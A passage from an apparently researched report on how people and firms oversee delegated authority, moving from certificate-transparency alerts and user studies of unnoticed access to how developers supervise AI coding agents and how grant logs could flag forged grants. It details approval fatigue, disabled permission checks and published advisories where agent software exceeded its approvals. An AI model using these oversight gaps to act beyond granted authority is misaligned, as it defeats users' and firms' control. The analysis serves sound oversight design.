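Such successes may have gone unreported, because a small firm that receives an alert and has the certificate revoked has little reason to publish the story. Google and Facebook had more reason, because Google had designed CT and Facebook had built a monitor. Outsiders publicised the 1.1.1.1 case, so Cloudflare could hardly have kept it quiet.

Failures are even harder to count. If nobody recognises a false certificate, nobody reports it, even though it may remain in the logs for anyone to see. Published cases alone therefore cannot show what share of false certificates principals find. If principals publicise half of what they find, ten published cases could mean that they found all of 20 false certificates or only 1% of 2,000.

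The study of hijacked domains partly corrects for this, because it began with traces of attacks instead of victims' reports and found hijacked domains that no earlier account had named. But it covers only one kind of attack, and most of its cases belong to a campaign that was already public. Its weekly scans can miss an attacker's server that was online for only a day. The researchers also discarded doubtful cases to avoid false accusations, and they describe their total as a lower bound, "perhaps a severe one".

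The method probably also misses some of the best examples of monitoring. About half of the false certificates took more than a week to appear in a scan, if they appeared at all. If an owner received an alert and stopped the attack on the first day, the attacker's server might never have appeared in the scans, and the domain would have been less likely to enter the list of 41. The study therefore undercounts attacks, especially those that owners noticed and stopped quickly.

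## User studies: whether people notice and withdraw access given in their name

Case reports leave out most failures. User studies avoid this problem by starting with a group of people and counting how many respond. Studies of the closest parallels to certificate alerts cover charges on phone bills, apps connected to Google accounts, login notifications, and managers' reviews of their staff's access to company systems.

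These studies test whether people can notice an unfamiliar entry without prompting, judge correctly whether an entry should be there once someone has pointed to it, and act by withdrawing the access or reporting the problem. In the detection formula, *r* combines judging and acting. The formula leaves out noticing because it assumes that principals without a monitor discover nothing, which the evidence from phone bills suggests is nearly true.

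### Unauthorised charges on phone bills

In the 2000s, US phone companies let other firms add charges to customers' bills. Inc21, a San Francisco company, used this arrangement between 2004 and 2009 to collect more than $37 million for services such as online directory listings. Call centres working for Inc21 faked many of the orders, some by splicing recordings of people's voices. These charges resembled forged grants because the records showed an approval the customer had never given.

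The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Inc21 and hired an expert, Howard Marylander, to survey Inc21's customers. Interviewers phoned 1,087 of them and asked whether they or their company had agreed to buy the service. Almost 97% said they had not, according to the judge's order, *Federal Trade Commission v. Inc21.com Corporation et al* (Alsup, 2010). Only 5% knew that the charges had appeared on their phone bills, with a range of 2.7% to 7.5% across the five services.

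Four of the services cost roughly $30 to $40 a month. The bills listed the charges separately, but customers could pay the total without reading each item. Inc21 also mailed new customers a welcome letter before charging them. At the peak, 100 to 200 letters a week came back as undeliverable, and about as many came back with notes from people who said they had not signed up or wanted to cancel. Investigators found a document in the owner's drawer that advised charging no more than $29.95, because the average small business assumes this is for phone charges and "does not review for five months". The owner said the document came from a competitor and that he had never read it.

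The 5% figure is approximate because the other 95% included people who did not remember or declined to answer. Customers who had already noticed the charge and cancelled may also have been harder to find in Inc21's records. The figure of one victim in 20 published by the FCC, the US communications regulator, comes from the same survey.

Even so, the few who complained had some effect. Verizon, a phone company, stopped billing for one of Inc21's services in 2005 and another in 2009, and Qwest, another phone company, stopped billing for one in 2008. This fits the earlier calculation that a bulk offender is likely to be exposed even if each victim has only a small chance of noticing. But Inc21 stayed in business for years because its owners applied again under other names, including their parents'.

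### Forgotten apps on Google accounts

Balash, Wu and colleagues studied apps' access to people's Google accounts in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021). People had granted most of this access themselves. An app may be able to read someone's calendar or send email from their account, and it can keep that access long after the person stops using the app.

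In spring 2021 the researchers surveyed 432 Google users through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and 52% remembered granting an app access to their account. Of the 432, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps connected to their account. Two-thirds of this group (143 people) had at least one app on the list, and they had six on average. One person had 49, and the oldest permission dated back almost seven years.

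Many had forgotten about this access. In the first survey, 95 of the returning participants had said they had not granted any app access or were unsure, but the extension showed that 52 of them had. Few people checked regularly. Among the 143 with apps, 24% said they never reviewed the list, 56% said they rarely did, and 18% said they did so monthly or yearly.

Participants spent a minute looking at their list of apps, then answered questions about the oldest, the newest and one chosen at random, or about fewer if they had only one or two.

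| App | Participants | Recalled authorising it | Wanted to keep it | Wanted to remove it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 143 | 81% | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| Newest | 117 | 74% | 56% | 30% | 15% |
| Random | 85 | 79% | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Nearly all of these apps were presumably genuine, yet for each type of app, 19% to 26% of participants could not say that they had authorised it. An unfamiliar entry is therefore weak evidence of forgery. If people reported every entry in a grant log that they did not remember, most of the reports would probably be false alarms.

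The list was more useful for finding access that people no longer wanted. After seeing it, 43% of those with apps (62 people) wanted to remove at least one of the apps they were asked about. Many participants mentioned apps they had stopped using, and some had deleted an app from their phone, assuming this also ended its access to their account. About 61% of those with apps said that at least one permission was unnecessary, but Google's page only let them remove all of an app's access, not individual permissions.

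About half of the 214 participants said they would change their settings, and 71% planned to review their apps in six months. Balash and colleagues did not check whether any of them did so. They warn that such answers may be an upper limit on what people really do, because participants tend to describe the behaviour they think researchers expect. The sample was young, with about two-thirds under 35.

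Most of these apps had much less authority than an AI agent might. The most common permission let an app edit a person's activity in Google Play Games, and the next most common let it see their email address. People might take more care over an agent that can spend their money, but participants' concern did not closely follow how much harm an app could do. They worried more about apps seeing their personal information than about apps changing their email or calendar. Some trusted an app merely because it worked with Google, and one wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google."

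### Responses to an unexpected login

Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, measured what people did after an alert. They recruited people in the US for what appeared to be a study of spatial reasoning, and each participant created an account on the study's website using their own email address. The analysis covered 229 participants and excluded 23 others who finished but gave unrelated answers or failed an attention check.

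A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login that had never happened. It said someone had signed in to their account from California, using Chrome on Windows. The other 110 received the same kind of email just after signing in themselves. The email, modelled on 72 real notifications from companies, told recipients to change their password if they did not recognise the login. Participants had two days to respond.

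Nobody in the group with genuine logins changed their password. In the group with the false login, 26 people did, or 22%. The rest failed at different points:

- **Noticing the email.** 25 of the 119 did not remember it, although some of them had opened it.
- **Judging the login.** 94 understood that the email was about a new login, but only 46 thought that someone had, or might have, broken into their account.
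- **Acting.** Since only 26 people changed their password, at least 20 of those 46 suspected a break-in and left the password alone.

The figures for judging may be too high, because participants explained what they had thought only after the researchers had told them the study's purpose.

People gave many reasons for doing nothing. Fifteen reacted without much thought, 14 found the email itself suspicious, and 11 said the login was their own. Smaller numbers did not understand the email, did not know what to do, were tired of such messages or did not care about the account. One participant wrote, "I had no idea, which is why I deleted it."

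The genuine notifications were easier to interpret because they arrived just after the login they described. An alert about a forged grant would lack this context, so the recipient would have to work out whether it referred to something they had approved, a colleague or relative using their account, or an intruder.

If *r* were 22% instead of the invented 50%, the chance of catching a single false certificate in the earlier example would fall from 3.5% to about 1.5%. The true rate could be higher for an account that people value, since this one held little of importance. It could also be lower, because the researchers could count only people who came back. Of the 613 who qualified after the first stage, 252 finished the study, and the others may have been less likely to read the study's emails.

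Markert and colleagues recommend that the email explain why the company sent it, which only 21% of the real notifications did. But they tested only one version of the email, so they could not measure how much an explanation would help.

### Managers who review their staff's access

Companies face a similar task in access reviews, in which a manager or the person responsible for a computer system periodically goes through a list of permissions and decides which ones each employee still needs. Unlike the owner of a website, the reviewer is at work and has been told to look, so the review mainly tests how well people judge permissions and act on their judgment.

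*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of one organisation in which reviewers withdrew only 1.2% of the permissions they examined. Ten specialists interviewed for the paper estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that estimate held for the organisation in the study, its reviewers withdrew at most one in 19 excessive permissions. This comparison is rough because nobody had established how many of the organisation's permissions were excessive.

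*Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) gives three reasons why reviewers approve too much: they have too many decisions to make, they may not understand what a permission allows, and removing one can disrupt someone's work. A careless review can also create a false sense of security, since the organisation has a record that a responsible person checked every permission. There is little research on how often reviewers' decisions are right. In *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, Kern (2026) knew of no work outside the dissertation on how to determine this after a review.

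Better interfaces have improved the speed of access reviews more than their accuracy. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews and concluded that reviewers need to know about an employee's job and current access, and about the history of the access rules. They designed an interface, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks. It improved accuracy in one task and reduced it in another.

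### Preselecting an answer

Baumer and colleagues tested a simpler change, filling in an answer before the reviewer started. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and a list of 160 permissions. Half of the permissions matched the employees' jobs and half were excessive. One group saw no preselected answers, a second saw "keep" preselected for every permission, and a third saw "remove" preselected for every permission. Participants could change any answer.

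The numbers of removals in this table follow from the averages that Baumer and colleagues published:

| Preselected answer | Excessive permissions removed, of 80 | Correct permissions removed by mistake, of 80 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 59 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 64 | 13 | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "remove" raised the total number of removals by about 14%, but roughly half of the additional removals were mistakes, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The change can still be worthwhile for security, because an employee who loses a necessary permission will complain, while an excessive permission may go unnoticed for years.

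Baumer and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the preselected answer were always right, by combining the "remove" group's decisions on excessive permissions with the "keep" group's decisions on correct ones. Participants still left about 16 of the 80 excessive permissions in place. People may therefore overrule correct suggestions from software that compares a grant log with the principal's records and suggests what to withdraw. They might follow such software more readily than the participants did, though, since half of the preselected answers that each participant saw were wrong.

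Participants without preselected answers removed three-quarters of the excessive permissions, probably far more than the reviewers in the real organisation did. The experiment was easier than a real review because everything participants needed was on one page, half of the permissions were wrong, and no real colleague would be annoyed by a removal. A forged entry in a grant log would be much rarer than the wrong permissions were here, and people tend to miss things they seldom find. Several of the researchers worked for Nexis, which makes the reviewing software used in the experiment.

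Some participants made little effort. One kept all 160 permissions and another removed them all, which in each case was the default answer. The six who finished within six minutes scored worse on average than they would have by changing nothing.

### One prompt and many prompts

User studies give reasonable support for asking people to review access. Google users who rarely looked at their list of apps found some they wanted to remove when they saw it, and 95% said the page helped them understand which apps and websites were linked to their account. More than half (55%) wanted a monthly email reminder to look at it, and another 37% wanted a yearly one. In the access-review experiment, 99 of 102 participants improved the permissions.

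However, all of these people were responding to a single request. Specialists who run access reviews told Baumer and colleagues that employees soon treat reminder emails as spam, and that some set up filters to hide them. One company required a written reason for certain approvals, and a reviewer typed question marks into every box. Some organisations add to the repetition by holding reviews every quarter when the rules require only one a year, because they expect some to fail for lack of participation.

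These accounts match that of the Cloudflare customer who stopped reading certificate alerts before turning them off. Attention probably declines with repetition, but none of the studies sent the same people repeated prompts and measured how their responses changed, so we don't know whether it halves after three prompts or thirty. This rate matters for AI agents because their users may also face frequent requests to approve individual actions.

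People prefer fewer, better-chosen alerts. In the login study, 60% wanted to hear about a login from a new device, 47% about one from a new location, and only 9% about every login. A grant log could likewise alert Adler only when an agent she has never used receives authority, or when a familiar agent receives much more than before. But an intruder who imitated her usual grants would then be less likely to trigger an alert.

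### Letting unused access expire

Another option is to end access unless the principal renews it, which removes the need to act on a forgotten grant. Balash and colleagues found support for this. If Google required participants to reapprove their apps, 59% would want to do so once a year and 29% once a month. Facebook introduced periodic expiry for apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected data on millions of people.

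Software could also decide which permissions to end first, based on how recently each was used. In the Google study, the odds that someone wanted to keep an app were about six times as high if they had used it in the past month. Google's page did not show when a person had last used each app, although its users would have found this helpful. Ending unused permissions would not stop an intruder who kept using a forged grant, so alerts would still be necessary.

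The Inc21 case suggests that many genuine permissions might lapse if silence meant refusal. During the lawsuit, the judge ordered Inc21 to write to its customers, asking whether they had agreed to buy its services and warning that the service might end if they did not reply. Inc21 sent 10,924 letters, and 36 customers replied that they had agreed. The survey had found that about 3.3% of customers for most of the services were genuine, which would be roughly 360 of those sent a letter. On that estimate, about nine in ten genuine customers did not reply.

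Few of them had much reason to, since only three of the 1,087 people surveyed said they had received any service. Someone who relied on an AI agent would be more likely to renew its authority, and if they missed the reminder, they would find out when the agent stopped working.

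## How users and firms oversee the authority of their AI agents today

Many services log an agent's actions as if the user had taken them. If Ruth Adler found an unfamiliar order in a shop's records, she could not tell from the records whether she, her shopping agent or an intruder had placed it.

### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

South traces this gap to the way agents connect. Many act under the user's own identity, so the service can record only that identity. Others present an identifier for the agent software, but it may reveal little. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has let any program register itself and receive an identifier without being linked to an accountable developer or company. Records can also be incomplete when a tool acts on an agent's request. The tool often has to call another service,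 such as a customer database, and MCP does not fully standardise how the tool should identify itself to that service.

South, too, recommends a token that names both the user and the agent. For Adler's order, it would work like this:

1. Adler logs in and authorises the agent to buy goods.
2. The login service issues a token that names Adler as the person delegating authority and the agent as the party using it.
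3. The agent sends the token to the shop with its order.
4. A checkpoint in front of the shop's systems reads both names, decides whether to allow the order and writes both names to the log.

If the agent handed part of the work to a second agent, the shop would also need proof of each delegation leading back to Adler. A gateway can translate the token for older systems that accept only a simple key, but the gateway's log may then be the only record containing both names.

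The method does not help with agents that operate a web browser as a person would. They press the same buttons as the user, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell agent and user apart. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, these agents would sign their requests to websites. A signature would show which company's agent was visiting, but not what authority the user had given it.

### Approving an action, granting authority and reviewing it later

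Even if the log records both names, Adler cannot determine from it whether the agent should still have access. That decision is separate from letting the agent place one order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant from an approval, a confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant.

Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, shows the user a dialogue box asking for approval before it does certain things. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, which is a small grant of authority.

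Reviewing a grant means checking later whether it should still stand. Zhou and Zhang give several reasons why it might not. While a message waits in a queue, its recipient's contact details may change or someone may withdraw approval for it. An agent that received part of a task may carry on after the agent above it has changed the plan, and a copy of data may survive after access to the original has ended.

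A grant log would mainly support this later review, but most of the available data describe approvals of single actions, and most come from people who use agents to write software.

### How often users approve requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. It published the 97% figure to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that the old system worked badly.

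The high approval rate among Claude Code's users is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical batch of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed permission to go outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex normally works. A second AI agent, which does not get tired or bored, examined all 720 and approved 713, or 99%. That is a larger share than Claude Code's users approved, although the rates are not strictly comparable because the two products ask about different things. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a person who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, nearly the same as someone who approves everything without reading it.

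Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, so the same people do not approve everything they are shown. However, they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to the agent's authority, such as wanting a different design.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

A better test is to insert a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

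Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

The refusal rate also fell as requests accumulated, from about 17% of testers early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a first indication of how quickly attention fades with repetition, which the earlier user studies had left open. However, the figures compare different testers, since each saw only one dangerous command, and those who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group.

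The testers had less at stake than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. If principals responded to alerts about false credentials no better than the testers did, the chance of catching one in the earlier example would fall from 3.5% to just under 1%. Principals might respond better to alerts than to permission requests because they can take their time, or worse because they can ignore an alert without holding up any work.

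An agent's requests for permission are often hard to understand, even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The reports cannot show how often such problems occur, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

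### Requests in plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people outside the software industry and described every action in ordinary words. In August 2026, 113 US participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

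One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. Participants in the third group began by setting standing rules for whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

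| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44 people) | Wrote standing rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests seen per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that judged every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. But Yan's participants had an easier task, because they saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which were excessive, and did not have to interpret computer commands. The result suggests that people can judge an agent's requests reasonably well when the requests are few and clearly worded.

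It may even understate their judgement, because an action could go beyond the assigned task and still be welcome. In each group, for example, at least 84% of the participants who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. But participants risked no real money or privacy, so some may have approved actions they would refuse in their own lives.

The standing rules did not protect people better. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "always" for 10, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133.

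Both actions in the private information category were excessive, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose to be asked. When the assistant asked those 23 whether it could read private messages, 17 agreed. Choosing to be asked was reasonable, because participants did not know in advance which requests would come up, but it gave them little protection.

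Yan could not determine why the standing-rules group approved more. Recruitment was also uneven, because Yan added people to that group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar among the randomised participants alone, but only 16 of them had written rules. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was still statistically reliable against the group that judged every action, but not against the group with model review.

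The 133 approvals would be as hard to catch in a grant log as Adler's over-broad $500 allowance, because each entry would match something the principal had agreed to. To find them, someone would have to compare the approvals with the original task. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling highly in control, so those who were less protected had little reason to look for a problem.

Unlike Yan's experiment, which measured what people did when they had to decide, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study of which data people want to share with agents. Participants first answered questions about their privacy concerns and then, at each decision, saw a warning to be careful. This is a sensible way to learn about preferences, but everyday requests come without such a warning.

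### Standing permissions for coding agents

Software developers make different choices from Yan's participants, and many give their agents broad standing permission. Anthropic examined rules that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write any code and run it with Python. Anthropic's wording suggests that these are shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

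Users could also avoid requests more quickly by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for commands. About 62% had done at least one of these at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI. A "sizable minority" of Codex users there had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person had given standing permission for a command that starts another copy of Codex with no checks. The researchers blame the interruptions, which make long unattended tasks almost impossible. A lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, since these users worked at a leading AI company.

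Both companies now offer automatic review instead. Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode unless the user had chosen another default. By April 2026, the equivalent mode accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop version processed inside OpenAI. The 97% approval rate therefore applies to a way of working that many users are giving up.

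Claude Code's automatic mode suspends the user's broadest permission rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules stay in force in automatic mode. A developer who allowed all Python commands in March to finish one job could leave automatic mode in November and find that permission active again.

According to Anthropic, the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports no figures on how often people reread or delete their rules. The data therefore show that people readily grant standing authority, but not whether they later revoke it.

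### Experienced users who approve less and interrupt more

People can keep supervising an AI agent after they stop approving each of its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes this case with data from Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

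This is plausible, but the increase in interruptions has a simpler explanation. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, which does not count as an interruption, while users who have turned off approval requests can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if people stopped the agent no more often than before. Users who stay for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who leave early, and may attempt harder tasks.

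*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, gives less weight to the change, stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, 91% of turns ran without interruption.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A more capable agent needs less correction, so the number of interventions alone does not establish how closely people supervise it.

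Anthropic also studied almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex work. These estimates come from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which judged each action separately and could not see how the companies had set up their agents.

Jellyfish Research, an analytics vendor, found a steeper decline in supervision on long tasks. Its *AI Agent Autonomy* counts a turn as having low supervision if the person was active for at most 30% of it. Supervision was low in 9% of ordinary turns but 83% of the longest 0.1%. The measure seems to depend largely on typing, so a developer who spent an hour reading the agent's output would look inactive. It also cannot show whether a person stopped the agent or gave it more information.

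### What developers say about their own supervision

Salerno and colleagues asked developers directly. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one way of overseeing their agents:

| Practice | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
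| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

These answers support Anthropic's view that many people supervise in other ways, but the same survey also contains evidence of fatigue. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, 20.6% approved them by default, and 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. One interviewee said they were concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

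The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums, and they described their own behaviour. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, yet only 13.6% of participants in Anthropic's test refused the dangerous command. The two groups may differ, but people probably overestimate how careful they are.

Fatigue and experience can both affect the same person. A developer may pay little attention to requests but still examine the finished code closely, because the code is what they need. Checking the code catches poor work but is less likely to reveal that the agent read a confidential file. Respondents seemed aware of this, since 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what their agents had accessed.

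Supervising an agent as it works would not protect a developer against a forged grant. An intruder who obtained authority in the developer's name would use it from another computer, so the developer would have no agent to interrupt and no result to check. Frequent interruptions are good evidence that developers watch the agents they are using, but little evidence of whether they would look through a list of agents they had never seen.

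### Supervision by firms

A firm has to know which agents it has before it can review them. None of these studies asked firms whether they keep a complete list of their agents, name a person responsible for each one, regularly review each agent's access, or can trace an agent's actions to an employee. Thirteen of Salerno and colleagues' 18 interviewees worked at companies with more than 500 people, but they described their own habits rather than their employers' records.

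The agents' developers cannot fill the gap from their own data. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group requests from other companies' software into sessions, so it cannot follow one of their agents from start to finish. It would be even less able to tell whether anyone at the company using the agent was responsible for it.

Some firms set permissions centrally. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made automatic review the default for all 550 of its employees, and that Gusto, another customer, adopted it because repeated permission requests were leading engineers to turn the checks off. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature. They show that a firm can decide how its agents ask for permission, but not that it knows what authority each agent already holds.

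South recommends that firms manage agents much as they manage staff accounts. Many companies use a standard called SCIM to create accounts for employees who join and close the accounts of those who leave. A draft extension would give each agent its own record, listing its owners and the groups it belongs to. A firm retiring an agent would delete this record, which would signal every connected service to remove the agent's access.

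A named owner could also receive alerts from a grant log. This could prevent false alarms like the one at Facebook, where the security team did not know that colleagues had approved the certificates. But the owner would still have to judge each permission, and access reviews by managers tend to fail at that step.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of developers wanted a lasting log of what their agents had done, and one interviewee asked for a permanent place to see which permissions were active. But developers who want a log may not read it. A study like the earlier one of Google accounts could show developers their standing rules, then check some weeks later which ones they had deleted.

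## Who could watch in the principal's place

If most principals never read a grant log, a forged grant will stay in use unless someone else finds it. The company that issues or hosts credentials could watch instead, as could browser makers and volunteer researchers, software that acts for the principal, or other agents in a chain of delegation. A good substitute knows what the principal authorised, gains something from checking, and can stop the credential or contact someone who can. Paid monitors don't meet the first condition, because they read the log without knowing what their customers authorised.

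### How Cloudflare matches certificates with its own orders

Cloudflare obtains certificates from CAs for its customers, so it knows which ones it ordered. Until 2026 it could not use this knowledge to filter alerts, because the system that ordered certificates shared no information with the one that read the logs. Yang and Nakarikanti describe how Cloudflare looked for an identifier that both systems could compute.

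The alerting system already computed a fingerprint that was the same for a precertificate and its final certificate, which prevented two alerts for one order. But the ordering system never receives the precertificate, so it could compute this fingerprint only after the final certificate arrived. By then the alerting system might have read the precertificate in the log, found no matching order and sent a needless alert.

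Cloudflare chose the public key instead. It exists before the CA logs anything, and it is identical in both versions of the certificate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cloudflare generates a new pair of keys for each certificate it orders.
2. Before the CA issues anything, the ordering system stores a SHA-256 hash of the public key.
3. The CA logs the precertificate and then the final certificate, both of which contain that key.
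4. The alerting system reads each entry, hashes the key in it and looks for the result among the stored hashes.
5. If it finds a match, it suppresses the alert. Otherwise it emails the domain owner.

An intruder who broke into a CA and issued a certificate for a customer's domain would normally use a new key, and the owner would get an alert. The intruder could avoid the alert by copying one of Cloudflare's public keys from an old log entry, but the certificate would be useless without the private key. Cloudflare also keeps the record of orders itself, so a break-in at the CA would not change it.

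A match proves that Cloudflare ordered the certificate, but not that the customer wanted it. If an intruder took over a customer's Cloudflare account and ordered a certificate there, the hashes would match and no alert would go out. Conversely, certificates that customers upload themselves always set off an alert, because Cloudflare did not generate their keys.

Cloudflare has a commercial reason to do this work, since at least one customer had turned off its alerts because they were too noisy. When a certificate comes from another source, Cloudflare can only tell the owner, who still has to ask the CA to revoke it.

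### The same method applied to three agent grants

Suppose that Ruth Adler's phone stores a hash of every grant she approves and checks each new entry under her name in a grant log against those hashes. The phone should hash the agent's key, scope and end date together, because an agent might use one key for many grants, whereas Cloudflare uses a new key for every certificate. If the phone hashed only the key, it would miss a change by an intruder at Northgate Pay, the invented payment service, who raised a familiar agent's limit from $500 to $5,000 and left the key unchanged.

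Both sides would also have to write these details identically, because "$500" and "$500.00" produce different hashes. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, uses a fixed encoding rule for this reason when hashing payments.

Here is how the comparison would treat three invented grants:

| Entry in the grant log | Record on Adler's phone | Result | What Adler does not know |
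|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar agent, purchases up to $2,000 | None | No match, so she gets an alert | An intruder forged the grant at Northgate Pay |
| Shopping agent, purchases up to $500 | The same | Match, so no alert | The limit is far above the $60 she meant to spend |
| Travel agent, access to her email until December | The same | Match, so no alert | The access continues, although her trip ended in February |

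Only the forged grant differs from Adler's record, so the method does not flag the other two. It would still save her a lot of reading. In the earlier cost example, reading 250 notices a year took $500 worth of her time, while reading three mismatches would take $6.

An approval record can also understate what an agent can do. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security advisories in which software went beyond an approval or a similar permission. In 12, the product did something the approval did not name, display or record. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on, such as a script or a setting, had changed. A phone that stored what Adler saw on the approval screen would detect nothing wrong in many such cases.

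False alarms occur when the principal gives permission in a form the software does not use. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs in which automatic checks wrongly flagged an agent for breaking its rules. In 15, the user had authorised a recipient in ordinary text, but the check relied on a separate list of permitted recipients. In the other seven, the rules were ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether permission to post on a website covered every page.

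Northgate Pay could run the comparison instead of Adler's phone. It could revoke a forged grant at once, but an intruder in its systems might add a false approval to its records as well as a false grant to the log. When DigiNotar compared certificates with office records, it found some of the rogue certificates but missed the one for google.com. An issuer may also be reluctant to announce its own failures.

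Issuers are better placed to prevent excessive grants than to find them later. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) tested a language model that chose which permissions a company's agent needed. On a sample of 60 records, the rate of excessive permissions was 1.3% measured against human choices, and 0.2% after a review found that half of the disagreements were human errors. The model was more likely to be too strict, with a 4.4% rate of wrongly denied permissions. The sample is small and the dataset synthetic, so the rates could be much higher in a real company, where nobody has written down exactly what each agent is for.

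### Browser makers and volunteer researchers

Outsiders can check everybody's certificates against the issuing rules without asking the owners, but they don't know which certificates an owner authorised. Strangers recognised the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 by such a check, although it took them more than 18 months. Browser makers have good reason to look, because false certificates endanger their users, and they can block a certificate or stop trusting the CA that signed it. A volunteer can only report a false certificate, and usually gains only a reputation for finding them, unless a scheme like IKP pays a reward.

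With a grant log, the shops and payment services that accept agents could refuse grants from a careless issuer, just as browser makers can refuse certificates from one. Outsiders could help them by checking for broken rules. For example, in *Mandato* (2026), a system of digitally signed mandates for agents, an agent that passes authority to a second agent may not widen that authority, drop any condition on the original mandate, or remove a requirement for human confirmation. Anyone who can read the whole chain of mandates can verify each signature and each step.

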